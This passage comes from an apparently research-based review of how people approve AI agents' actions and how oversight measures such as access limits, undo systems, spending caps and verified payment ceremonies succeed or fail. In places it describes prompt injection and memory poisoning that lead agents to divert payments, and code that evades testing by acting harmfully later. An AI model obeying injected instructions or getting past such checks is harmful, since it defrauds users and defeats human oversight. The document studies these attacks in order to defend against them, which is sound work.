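Two other randomised trials found no benefit from training. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked phishing links more often than the rest. In a later, smaller study by Lain and colleagues, training helped a little, but no more than emails warning of consequences for anyone who failed again, so the benefit may have come more from the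 reminder than from the content of the training.

Approving an agent's action is a different task from judging an email. Someone might learn to distrust strange links and still approve a transfer that their own assistant recommends. To test whether training helps operators, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones months after the training and compare trained operators with untrained ones.

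### Narrower access

Some measures limit the damage even if nobody notices that something is wrong. The simplest is to narrow the agent's access. An agent without access to bank records can't read them, however the user answers a permission prompt.

Yan's experiment shows that such a limit works well when all the actions it covers are unnecessary. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so the ten people who chose "never" for that kind of action blocked 20 attempts without blocking anything necessary. The group's six other "never" rules covered both necessary and unnecessary actions, and blocked 11 of each. A narrower rule could do better, for example by letting an agent pay for airport rides but not for lounge passes.

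A limit can fail if the program that enforces it misclassifies a tool. The assistant in the experiment followed fixed rules, but Yan also built a program that uses a language model to sort real tools into categories. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent.

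Hossain and colleagues tested a stricter approach in which their program blocked violations instead of showing them to a person. In 120 runs with malicious instructions, one small agent took forbidden actions in 52 runs without the block and 6 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the block and 100 with it. When the record of the agent's earlier steps was incomplete, the program blocked whatever it could not assess, and the agent completed only 76.7 per cent of harmless tasks.

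Limiting access does not prevent misuse of the access a job requires. Ruth's payment agent must be able to pay suppliers, so a thief who gets a false account number into its memory can still divert payments.

### Actions that can be undone

Grigorev would have lost little if he had been able to reverse the destroy command himself. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that can undo an agent's changes to its workspace. Caper saves a copy of the workspace, runs the proposed command inside a container with no network connection, and records what changes. A separate AI model reads a short report of the effects and compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

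Caper can catch harm hidden in the code that a routine-looking command runs. The test used 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 71.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks with no approval step, 62.7 per cent with Claude Code's auto mode and 7.8 per cent with Caper. Caper blocked 1 per cent of the harmless tasks.

They also tested the staging file system that Zhong and colleagues proposed, which shows the agent what it has changed and lets it undo the changes. Harm fell to 35.3 per cent. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the 36 in which it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. The trial had no human participants, so it did not test the design's final human review.

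On a broader set of 682 tasks, the staging system did no better than having no approval. Harm occurred in 21.2 per cent of tasks with staging and 19.7 per cent without approval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to leaked secrets, because restoring a file can't recall a password that the agent has already sent. Caper reduced harm to 6.7 per cent on the same tasks, partly because it cut off the network while the command ran. But it left more work unfinished, and the agent safely completed 48.6 per cent of tasks, down from 57.4 per cent without approval. Each decision also took about three seconds.

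Caper's remaining weaknesses are mostly outside the container. A task that needs the live internet can't run fully in isolation, and malicious code could detect the test and do harm only later. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt in this way. Restoring Ruth's files from a saved copy also can't recover transferred money once the thief has withdrawn it.

### Spending limits and delays

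For payments, the firm can limit the amount instead. With a cap of 5,000 euros a day, stealing 40,000 would take at least eight days, which gives Ruth or the bank time to notice. The cap doesn't stop a thief who takes small sums that look like ordinary bills, and it delays payment of genuine large invoices. If Ruth can lift the cap with one click, an attacker can get past it by persuading her to do so.

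Yan suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels them, but did not test this. A countdown of a few seconds helps only if the user is watching, while a delay of a day also gives other people a chance to find the problem.

Delaying the installation of new releases protects against attacks on open-source software only if the attack is discovered before the delay ends. npm removed the malicious versions of axios within three hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided them. A one-day wait would not have kept out the xz backdoor, which went undiscovered for weeks. Waiting also means running old software for longer, even when the new release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

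## Mathematical models of one person's decisions

Mathematical models can forecast how a person would decide under conditions that no trial has covered. Three regularities matter for approvals: people judge a risk from the few cases they remember, refuse only once their suspicion reaches a certain level, and tend to count repeated information more than once.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the actions Ruth's payment agent proposes are harmful. Reading a request carefully takes her 1 unit of effort and always reveals any harm. Approving it unread saves that unit, but a harmful action that goes through causes a loss of 200 units. On average, unread approval saves 1 unit and loses 0.01 × 200 = 2, which leaves her 1 unit worse off per action than reading, so she should read every request.

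### Deciding from a few remembered cases

Ruth doesn't know that 1 per cent of actions are harmful. She has only her past approvals to go on, so she is making what psychologists call a decision from experience. In a simple model, she recalls a few past actions and picks whichever option would have worked out better in them. If she recalls five, the probability that none was harmful is 0.99^5, or about 95 per cent. She then remembers only saved effort and approves without reading. In the other 5 per cent of cases, she remembers a loss that far outweighs the savings, and she reads. She would have to recall at least 69 actions to have a better than even chance of remembering a harmful one.

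*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared choices based on experience with choices based on a written description. In the study, 100 students chose between gambles for small sums of real money. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent risk of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who had to learn the odds by pressing buttons and seeing what came up. Ruth faces a similar choice between a small certain cost and a rare large loss.

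The students who pressed buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses per problem across both options, so many had seen the rare outcome less often than its odds would suggest, or not at all. All 12 students who had seen the loss of 32 less often than expected took the risk, compared with 6 of the other 13. The students' later presses also predicted their choices better than their earlier presses did.

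Critics replied that these people may have weighed the evidence correctly and just had too little of it. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events by more than this sampling error explains. Which explanation is right affects how to design warnings. If people have never met a harmful request, an employer could show them a full record of past harm once. If they have met some but recall only a few cases when they decide, a reminder has to appear with the prompt.

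### An experiment on checking

The closest experiment to Ruth's case supports the second explanation. In *Click Or Skip* (Roth, Wänke and Erev, 2016), 48 people, mainly students, each decided 100 times whether to check a product before accepting it. Accepting it unchecked paid 2 points nine times in ten and lost 11 otherwise. Checking cost 1 point and prevented the large loss, so it paid slightly more on average. Nobody told the participants the odds, but after every choice they saw what both options would have paid, so each of them saw about ten large losses.

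In the first round, 71 per cent checked. The share fell to 54 per cent in the second round and 23 per cent in the third, and averaged 41 per cent over all 100 rounds. The researchers had predicted 34 per cent from a model in which people recall between one and nine past rounds. For Ruth, harm is ten times rarer, and the same model predicts that she will read about 5 per cent of requests.

The model also predicts that people will check too often when checking usually helps but occasionally causes a large loss, as when a driver looks at a text message. In two experiments of this kind, people checked about 64 per cent of the time, although they would have earned more by never checking.

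A final experiment, with 40 people, compared two ways to encourage checking. Cutting the cost of checking by 80 per cent raised the rate of checking from 17.7 to 27.3 per cent. A small bonus for each check, worth as much on average as the cost cut, raised it to 60 per cent. Roth and colleagues explain that the bonus made checking the best choice in most rounds, whereas with the lower cost some other option was still better in every round.

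This is a reason to doubt that faster prompts alone would make Ruth read more. A firm could instead make reading useful most of the time, for example by showing her the remaining budget on the same screen as the account number. Paying her for each check is riskier than it was in the laboratory, because a single click completed the check in the experiment, whereas Ruth could open a request and collect the bonus without reading it.

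A firm could also reduce the number of harmless prompts. If a filter removed 91 per cent of them and no harmful ones, about one prompt in ten would be harmful. The chance that none of five recalled cases involved harm would fall from 95 to 59 per cent. An attacker who first sends many genuine-looking requests adds harmless prompts, which makes Ruth less likely to think of harm.

### Instance-based learning

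The simple model treats all memories alike, but people remember recent and similar events more easily. Instance-based learning takes both into account. In this theory, a person stores each experience as an instance, which consists of a situation, an action and its outcome. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021), in *SpeedyIBL*, set out the current version of the theory in three equations. The first gives the activation of instance i, or how easily it comes to mind:

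Aᵢ = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d) + α Σ Sim + noise

Here t is the present, and the first sum covers each past time t′ at which the person met that instance. The decay rate, d, controls how fast memories fade. Sim measures how much a feature of the remembered situation resembles the present one, and α is the weight given to resemblance. The random noise makes the same person choose differently on different occasions. The activations then determine the probability of retrieving each memory:

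Pᵢ = e^(Aᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(Aⱼ/τ)

The sum covers all the memories of the option under consideration. The lower the value of τ, the more the strongest memories dominate. Finally, blending averages the remembered outcomes, x, weighted by those probabilities:

V = Σ Pᵢxᵢ

The person picks the option with the highest V.

Suppose Ruth remembers her last 100 requests as separate instances, all equally similar to the present one, and exactly one of them was harmful. When she reads a request, she also learns what would have happened if she had approved it unread. If we ignore the noise and set d and τ both to 0.5, a memory's weight is one divided by its age, counted in requests, and the 100 weights add up to about 5.19. If the harm happened a requests ago, its retrieval probability is P = 1/(5.19a). Approving a request unread has a value of 1 − 200P, compared with zero for reading it.

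Right after the harm, P is 0.19 and the value of approving without reading is about −38, so Ruth reads. Ten requests later the value is still about −3. After 38 requests it rises above zero and she stops reading, although the risk has not changed. Since harm occurs about once in 100 requests, in this model she reads roughly a third of the time, mostly after incidents.

That careful period can be shorter when a new request resembles the harmless ones Ruth remembers. If α is 1 and the new request matches the harmless memories perfectly (Sim = 1) and the harmful one not at all (Sim = 0), Ruth reads for only five requests after the harm. An attacker can therefore gain by making a new fraud look different from the last one and similar to ordinary business. A useful prompt would show Ruth a past fraud that shares the new request's important feature, such as a changed account number.

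People's caution doesn't always decline as smoothly as it does under these settings. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a "wavy" effect that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev reported in 2015. After a rare event, people act as if it matters less and less for about three rounds. Their sensitivity to it then increases, peaks 12 to 15 rounds after the event, and fades again. If approvals follow this pattern, Ruth could be careless just when her firm assumes the last incident has made her alert.

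### Tests on phishing emails

In *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, Cranford, Singh and colleagues compared an instance-based learning model with 298 people who each judged 60 emails. The middle 40 emails served as training, and for each person a quarter, half or three quarters of these were phishing. The model judged each email by how closely its wording resembled that of emails in memory. People who had seen more phishing in training later recognised more of it but also raised more false alarms. The model showed the same pattern, with a slightly stronger effect.

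The researchers had first set the model's memory decay rate to zero, because an earlier version with the usual rate of 0.5 had classified too many emails as harmless. They argued that people come to the task with years of experience with email, and that these memories have already faded as far as they will. They also changed two other settings and made phishing emails half of the model's starting memory, a far larger share than people receive.

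These choices strongly affect the forecast. With no decay, Ruth's one harmful memory would have the same weight as each of the other 99. Approving without reading would then have a value of 1 − 200/100 = −1, and she would read every request. The same equations therefore predict careless or perfect checking depending on the decay setting, and the setting that suited emails may not suit approvals.

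Cranford and colleagues then ran the model on a different task, in which 97 people had rated how suspicious other emails looked. The model matched the average ratings and the spread between people well. But they had to randomise its starting memories and add extra phishing emails to them, so the match was only partly a prediction.

Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, tried to predict each person's individual answers. They kept the personal memory but replaced the fixed equations with neural networks, which learn the link between memories and decisions from data. The networks matched people's decisions better overall, but worse when they had only ten emails per person to learn from. With so little data, their accuracy also dropped when the last ten emails were of a different kind, but the accuracy of instance-based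 learning did not. That robustness would be useful in a security model because attackers change their methods.

With enough data, the models generally predicted the decisions of accurate people better than those of inaccurate people. But employers most want to predict the people who fall for phishing. Chen and colleagues suspect that someone who often makes mistakes makes them in several different ways.

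Two university theses point to another limit. *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* found that such models were better at predicting quick, intuitive answers. In *Evaluating text representations in cognitive models of human decision making*, early versions were poor at capturing how people recall and interpret complex emails. These models may therefore predict the behavior of someone who clicks through prompts better than that of someone who studies a long command.

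A model that can predict a person's errors could also help train that person. *Modeling the Training of Human and GPT-4 Social Engineering Attack Recognition* (Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such a model in anti-phishing training. In the paper's experiment, people found emails that a human and an AI had written together harder to judge than emails written by either alone. A model that selects the emails a person most needs to practise on could also help an attacker choose the ones most likely to deceive that person, so an employer should protect it like any other sensitive record.

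### Signal detection

So far, Ruth's only decision has been whether to read a request, and reading has always revealed any harm. In practice, she can read a request and still misjudge it. Signal detection theory attributes such errors to two separate factors. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is how suspicious a request must look before the person refuses it.

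Suppose every request gives Ruth some impression of danger, x. For harmless requests, x follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For harmful ones, the curve has the same shape but an average of d′. She refuses whenever x is greater than c. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then:

share of harmful requests stopped = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

share of harmless requests stopped = 1 − Φ(c)

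A given x is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, Ruth should refuse when this ratio exceeds β, which is the odds that a request is harmless multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Let d′ be 1.5. If both errors are equally bad, β is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and its logarithm is 4.60, so c = 0.75 + 3.06 = 3.81. Ruth then stops 1 − Φ(2.31), or about 1 per cent, of the harmful requests. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to 0.99 and c to 0.74. She then stops 1 − Φ(−0.76), or about 78 per cent, of the harmful requests and 1 − Φ(0.74), or about 23 per cent, of the harmless ones.

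| Condition | Best criterion | Harmful requests stopped (per cent) | Harmless requests stopped (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent harmful, equal costs, d′ = 1.5 | 3.81 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 10 per cent harmful, equal costs, d′ = 1.5 | 2.21 | 24 | 1.3 |
| 1 per cent harmful, a miss costs 100 times more, d′ = 1.5 | 0.74 | 78 | 23 |
| 1 per cent harmful, a miss costs 100 times more, d′ = 3 | 1.50 | 93 | 7 |

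Someone who approves 99 per cent of harmful requests may therefore be making the best use of poor evidence, given the consequences that person faces. An employee who gets complaints about every delayed payment, but loses no money to fraud, has good reason to set a high criterion. The employer bears the cost of a miss, so would want a much lower criterion. But with a d′ of 1.5, only about one refusal in 30 would be correct at that lower criterion, so Ruth might soon raise it again.

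Telling her to be more careful only lowers the criterion. Better evidence raises sensitivity, so she can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. The formulas can also be used to estimate both quantities from observed refusals. For the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' trial of permission prompts, they give a sensitivity of about 1.3 with the plainest prompt and 1.8 with the one that showed an action's consequences. The volunteers also became more willing to refuse, so the criterion changed too. These estimates are rough because they pool different people and requests.

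A count of missed attacks can't distinguish low sensitivity from a high criterion. Anthropic's testers who approved a planted command may have had either. To tell which, researchers also need to know how often the same people refuse harmless commands.

Planting harmful requests as tests would mainly change Ruth's criterion. If tests raised the share of harmful requests to 10 per cent, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, Ruth would stop 24 per cent of harmful requests with her best criterion, instead of 1 per cent. Correct detections and false alarms both increased in Cranford and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with a change in criterion. Ruth could relax again once the tests stopped, so a firm would have to keep running them.

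An attacker can also affect both quantities. Making a harmful request look routine lowers Ruth's sensitivity. Triggering many false alarms makes refusals seem burdensome and may push her to raise her criterion. A firm can counter this by relieving her of the burden of false alarms, for example by letting a colleague resolve doubtful requests without delaying the rest.

### Counting one source three times

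One of the requests is a transfer to a new account number, which is much riskier than the average action. Ruth thinks it unlikely that the supplier has changed banks and puts the odds at 1 to 9, or 10 per cent. Then a letter announces the change. Suppose such a letter is three times as likely to arrive if the change is real as if it is not. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds:

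1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Ruth should now believe in the change with a probability of 25 per cent, and she should not pay.

The mail agent, the payment agent and the assistant all tell her that the supplier has changed banks, but each of them got this from the same letter. If she treats their reports as three independent pieces of evidence, she multiplies by 3 each time:

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75 per cent, so she pays. If five agents repeated the letter, the same error would raise her estimate to 96 per cent. The error, which economists call correlation neglect, is to treat pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source.

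*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people make this error when they have everything they need to avoid it. Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more for accuracy. Some saw four independent estimates from four computers. Others saw the first computer's estimate directly, along with three reports that each averaged it with one of the remaining estimates. This second group knew how the reports were calculated and could recover the original estimates with simple arithmetic.

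Suppose the first computer reports 100 and the other three report 20 each. The average of the four is 40. If each of the other three estimates is first averaged with the 100, the participant sees 100, 60, 60 and 60, which average 70. Many participants failed to correct for this double counting, so their estimates moved too far towards the repeated number. Participants differed greatly, and some corrected for it fully. Most had the mathematical skill to do so but approached the problem in the wrong way. Directing their attention to the underlying independent estimates had a large effect.

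An approval prompt could do the same by showing "three agents report this, all from one letter dated 3 March" instead of three green ticks. This requires agents to record each claim's source and pass it on with the claim. Otherwise, an attacker needs to get only one false statement into the system, and the agents that repeat it will appear to confirm it independently.

Even when reports are labeled by origin, three agents that read different documents may share an error if they run on the same model, so their reports count as more than one piece of evidence but less than three. Ruth shouldn't ignore all repetition, though. If one of the agents had telephoned the supplier on an old number, its report would deserve full weight.

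### A model of employees and its proposed transfer to agents

These models leave out most of what happens in a workplace. Kürtz (March 2026) tries to include it in *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, which combines established theories of behaviour with security management literature, informal conversations with experts and the published views of security chiefs.

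Kürtz's model has 13 factors. Motivation, knowledge and formal role shape a person's attitude to security. That attitude and the organisation's culture and rules shape what the person intends to do. Whether the person acts on that intention depends on their skills, how usable the tools are, and their agency (the freedom and authority to act). It also depends on the situation, including stress and time pressure, and on how the person assesses it. Ruth might spot a suspicious transfer and still approve it because her manager wants it paid today. In the signal detection model, her approval would have to be represented as a high criterion, whereas Kürtz's model includes her authority and the firm's culture as possible causes.

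Kürtz proposes using the same factors to anticipate attacks on AI agents. A person's role would correspond to the instructions that define an agent's job, and organisational culture to the agent's alignment training or its collaboration with other agents. Usability would matter too. Just as employees get round security measures that are awkward to use, an agent might prefer a malicious web page in clean text to a legitimate one behind a login.

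Researchers could test that last idea by giving an agent the same facts on an easily readable page and a protected one, then varying how hard the protected page is to reach. Kürtz did not run such a test, and his model has no equations, so it can't predict how often an employee or an agent will fail. He also acknowledges that the model greatly simplifies how people decide.

Comparing people with agents may help designers think of attacks they would otherwise miss, but it is weak evidence that remedies for people will work for agents. A safety prompt worked for GPT-5.4, while people overlooked the disclaimer in HAT-Lab, which suggests that the same factor can need different remedies in people and agents.

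### Fit, prediction and life outside the laboratory

Roth and colleagues provide the best evidence of genuine prediction, because they took their model's one adjustable number from earlier studies of other tasks. The model predicted checking rates of 34, 64 and 64 per cent in the three experiments with a single product, and the observed rates were 41, 64 and 64. It failed for the first choice, where it assumes a 50 per cent chance of checking but more than 70 per cent of people checked. It is therefore more useful for forecasting how people respond to a familiar prompt than to a new one.

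Averages also hide large differences between people. When Roth and colleagues fitted the model to each participant in the first experiment, the largest number of cases a person seemed to recall ranged from 1 to at least 55. These differences matter less for Ruth because harmful requests are so rare. Even if she recalled 55 requests, there would be a 58 per cent chance that none was harmful.

The laboratory gambles differ from approvals because participants faced the same problem repeatedly, for tiny sums, and learned the result at once. Roth and colleagues regard this simplicity as the main weakness of their work, although they cite evidence that people also underweight rare events when they choose only once a day. Chen and colleagues add that office workers judge emails while doing other things and may have little time. In *The future of decisions from experience*, Olschewski et al. (2023)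 call on researchers to connect such experiments more closely to real decisions.

Missing feedback could make Ruth less careful than the gamblers. If she never finds out about half of the harmful actions she approves, harm will seem to occur in 0.5 per cent of cases, and the chance that she recalls no harm in five cases will rise to 97.5 per cent. Larger stakes could make her more careful, since she may remember a single fraud for years if it nearly ruins the firm.

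For the same case, the small-sample model predicts that Ruth reads about 5 per cent of requests, at scattered times, while instance-based learning with decay predicts that she reads a long run of requests after each incident. Without decay, it predicts that she reads every request. A company could test these predictions by planting a harmful request, telling the users who approve it what they missed, and recording how carefully they read the next 50 requests.

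## Formal verification with people who err

Unlike a forecast of how often Ruth reads requests, model checking can show whether the payment system is safe when she fails to read one, though only for a simplified description of the system. A program called a model checker works out every state the system can reach and tests whether any breaks a stated rule. Safety analysts have traditionally left people's errors out of such descriptions. They considered the operator only as a safeguard against hazards elsewhere in the system, according to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023).

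### Checking every state of a payment

Suppose Ruth wants to pay Tom's firm, which uses account A, and an attacker wants the money to go to account B. The assistant proposes a payment, Ruth approves or refuses it, and the bank carries out what she has approved. Three facts describe the state of this system: which account the assistant has proposed (none, A or B), what Ruth has decided (nothing yet, to approve or to refuse), and where the bank has sent money (nowhere, A or B). That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

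The property to check is that the bank makes no payment Ruth did not intend, which here means that it never pays B. In the notation of many model checkers, this is

G ¬(paid = B)

where G means "in every state from now on" and ¬ means "not".

The analyst also writes down which steps can happen. The assistant can propose either account, since someone may have tampered with it. Ruth compares the number with the one in her records, then approves A or refuses B. The bank pays only after she approves. The model checker starts before the assistant has proposed anything and follows every possible step until it finds no new states. It reaches six of the 27: nothing proposed, A proposed, B proposed, A approved, B refused and A paid. The bank has not paid B in any of them, so the property holds.

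If Ruth can skip the comparison and approve whatever appears, the system can reach two more states, B approved and B paid. The property now fails, and the model checker prints a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Here, the assistant proposes B, Ruth approves it without comparing, and the bank pays B.

A person could check eight states on paper, but realistic models have thousands or millions. Wang and Pinto contrast formal verification, which covers everything the model allows, with simulation, which tests only the scenarios someone chooses to run.

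The analyst still has to decide which errors to allow. If Ruth could do anything at all, the property would always fail, because she could pay B from her own banking screen. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) gives the example of a pilot, who can always cause a crash.

### Errors generated from a task description

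Bolton and colleagues start from a description of how an operator should do a job, broken down into single actions such as key presses. Their program lets the operator do each action correctly, leave it out, repeat it, or do something else instead or as well. The analyst sets a maximum number of errors, and the model checker tries every way of making them, so nobody has to guess in advance which mistake will matter.

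They tested the method on a model of a radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with x-rays. The x-ray mode needs about 100 times as much beam current, and a device called a spreader must be in place to spread and weaken the beam. The property was that the beam never fires at x-ray power while the spreader is out of place.

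With an operator who made no errors, the property held in all 1,648 states. With one error allowed, the model checker found this counterexample:

1. The operator wants the electron beam but presses X instead of E. The machine moves the spreader into place and sets the power for x-rays.
2. The operator sees the wrong treatment data on the screen, goes back and presses E.
3. The spreader moves out of place, but the power takes longer to change.
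4. The operator confirms the treatment, sees that the beam is ready, and fires it at x-ray power without the spreader.

The operator had noticed the slip and corrected it in the usual way, so a warning to check the screen would not have helped. Bolton and colleagues changed the design so that the machine shows the beam as ready only once the power is at the correct level. The property then held with up to four errors.

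The flaw closely resembles one in the real Therac-25. The example shows that the program can find a dangerous sequence without anyone entering the operator's mistake by hand. It does not prove that the researchers would have found the flaw beforehand, because they knew the machine's history when they built their model.

In the payment example, leaving out one action produces the skipped comparison. If Ruth instead repeats an action and approves Tom's bill twice, the bank pays it twice. The rule "never pay B" would miss this, because both payments go to A. The analyst needs a fuller property, which requires each payment to match a different one that Ruth intended. The bank can satisfy it by accepting each approval only once.

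In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass generate errors from misapplied knowledge of how to do a task, such as when to start or finish an activity. Ruth might know how to check a payment but stop when the supplier's name matches, without checking the account number.

### Security ceremonies and grades of fallibility

A security protocol sets out the messages that computers exchange to achieve a goal such as proving who sent a payment order. A security ceremony also includes the steps that people perform, such as reading a code from a phone and typing it in.

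*Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) uses a program called Tamarin to check protocols that involve people. Tamarin looks for attacks by someone who controls the network, and its proofs cover any number of simultaneous runs. The paper distinguishes three kinds of people. An infallible person follows the protocol exactly. An untrained person may do anything, including telling the attacker everything they know. A rule-based person does not know the protocol but always follows a few simple rules, such as entering a password only on one device.

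One of the protocols, MP-Auth, is meant to protect people whose computer an attacker controls. The person types a transaction into the computer, and a separate, trusted device shows the transaction the bank's server received. The person presses OK on the device to confirm it. Tamarin proved this secure for an infallible person but found an attack on an untrained one. The attacker sends a transaction of their own, the device displays it correctly, and the person presses OK without reading it.

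Basin and colleagues then had the device display a fresh code with the transaction and made the person type the code in to confirm. The person has to look at the display to do this, but an untrained person may copy the code and ignore the account number beside it. Tamarin proved the new version secure only for people who compare every transaction they see with the one they meant to make.

The researchers extended another protocol, Phoolproof, to cover transactions. It was then the only one of the six telephone-based protocols they compared that protected even untrained people. The person enters the transaction on the trusted device, which signs it, so the computer cannot change the transaction without invalidating the signature. Bonneau and colleagues had earlier rated Phoolproof equal to Cronto in every security category, but Cronto's version for transactions is safe only if the person compares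 the details.

The attacker-controlled computer could equally be Ruth's compromised assistant. Suppose it shows Ruth account A but asks the bank to pay B. The table shows whether the bank can make a payment that Ruth did not intend.

| Arrangement | Ruth always compares | Ruth may skip comparing |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows Ruth the real request | Property holds | Property fails |
| The compromised assistant controls what Ruth sees | Property fails | Property fails |
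| A separate device shows the request the bank received | Property holds | Property fails |
| Ruth enters the payment on the separate device | Property holds | Property holds |

A payment limit does not restore the property, because a small theft is still a payment that Ruth did not intend, but it does guarantee a weaker one, such as that unintended payments never total more than 5,000 euros a day. The day's total starts at zero, and the bank refuses any payment that would take it above 5,000. No sequence of steps by Ruth and the assistant can therefore exceed the limit, provided that neither can raise it.

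All these proofs assume that Ruth's intention is sound. Basin and colleagues acknowledge a similar assumption, that the details a person has noted down reflect what they want. If a forged letter convinces Ruth that Tom's firm has moved to account B, she will enter B on the trusted device herself. The bank then makes the payment she intended, so the property holds, but the thief gets the money. To detect this attack, the analyst has to include the supplier's true account in the property and the source of Ruth's information in the model.

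One of the researchers' rules could help here. A person who follows it rejects a certain kind of information, such as links to software updates, no matter who sends it. Saayman, the axios maintainer, would have been safe if he had refused to install the supposedly missing software from the meeting. Ruth could refuse any new account number that arrives in a message.

Rule-based people in this model never misapply a rule, so the model leaves out the rule-based mistakes in Reason's scheme. They also either always follow a given rule or never do. *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* is finer-grained, describing four kinds of human threat and checking the property against meaningful combinations of them. An analyst could then learn that a payment system withstands a skipped comparison or a shared password alone, but not the two together.

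### Mistakes that spread to other parties

If a model of the bank allows only the expected steps, the bank will not respond when Ruth departs from them, and the run will end harmlessly. Real software often accepts unexpected input, perhaps because its developers added exceptions after seeing how people behaved. *X-Men*, by Sempreboni and Viganò, presents a program that accounts for this. The program makes a person skip, replace or add an action, then changes the other parties' steps so that the run can continue. Sempreboni and Viganò call these changes mutations, and Tamarin checks each altered ceremony.

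They applied it to the Oyster card, which passengers on the London Underground touch on a reader when they enter and leave. They found that passengers can pay too much even without an attacker. A passenger who forgets to touch in makes an "incomplete journey", for which the maximum fare was between £8.00 and £19.80. Someone who enters with one card and leaves with another makes two incomplete journeys, and someone who touches the reader with a wallet containing two cards may pay twice.

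The researchers' other case was a system for logging in to Google's applications through a single identity check. Google's implementation had shortened the signed statement that confirms a user's identity, so a dishonest service could reuse it to pose as that user. *X-Men* generated the shortened statement as if a person had left part of it out by mistake, and Tamarin found the attack.

People already knew about these flaws, and the transport authority had put up posters warning passengers about the Oyster problems. Sempreboni and Viganò based their Oyster model on their own experience using the card, not on an official specification. Their contribution was to generate the faulty versions automatically, whereas earlier analysts had written them by hand or watched what people did.

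The method can raise false alarms because it changes the machines' responses to fit the person's mistake. Suppose Ruth confirms one payment with the code for another. *X-Men* could let the bank accept the code, and the property would fail, but her actual bank might reject the code. Sempreboni and Viganò propose turning such attacks into tests of the real system. The firm could ask its bank to try the wrong code on a test account.

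### A reception kiosk with a language model

*User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (Quamara and Viganò, 2025) applies the method to a kiosk designed for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. Visitors talk to an animated receptionist that uses a language model. They scan the code in their invitation, open a link that the kiosk emails to them, and receive another code for the building's turnstiles. Quamara and Viganò added a mutation called disorder, in which a person does steps in the wrong order.

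In one flawed sequence, a visitor scans the invitation again instead of opening the link, and the kiosk accepts the scan and sends another link. In another, a visitor with two bookings scans both codes and may get the kiosk to identify them twice. A visitor might also open a link from a different booking, and the system could wrongly let them in if it does not check that the link matches the booking.

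The language model is barely part of this analysis. Quamara and Viganò assume that the kiosk works normally and represent it as a short, fixed series of messages. The analysis therefore doesn't cover cases where the chatbot misunderstands a visitor or someone persuades it to give out a code. The researchers' threat model includes faults in the kiosk, but they chose to analyse only visitors' mistakes.

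The results are also preliminary. According to the text, Tamarin found no attack when a visitor used the code from a different booking throughout, but the table of results lists two violations for showing the wrong code. The researchers say Tamarin found no attack because everything in the run was consistent with the wrong booking. They suggest that the kiosk also compare the time of the visit with the appointment time.

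Verifying the procedure around a language model is more practical than verifying the model. An agent can write more texts than anyone could check, but a payment system may allow it only a few actions. In the payment example, the assistant can propose either account at any time and for any reason, so the proof does not depend on how it chooses. Spera's 2026 work on combined capabilities has the same advantage, because his closure contains everything a set of agents and people could reach together, whatever their goals.

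### Adding probabilities

The proofs so far show whether an unintended payment is possible. Analysts can also assign a probability to each step and calculate how likely such a payment is. Suppose Ruth misses a tampered payment with probability 0.7. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate and their errors are independent, both miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Two people in the same office are unlikely to make independent errors. THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, includes formulas for this. Swain and Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for analysing the work of nuclear plant operators. If N is the second reviewer's usual probability of missing the payment, the probability that they miss it when the first reviewer has already done so is

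w + (1 − w)N

where w depends on which of five levels of dependence the analyst chooses. For N = 0.7, the results are:

| Dependence | w | Second reviewer misses if the first did | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.700 | 0.490 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.715 | 0.501 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.743 | 0.520 |
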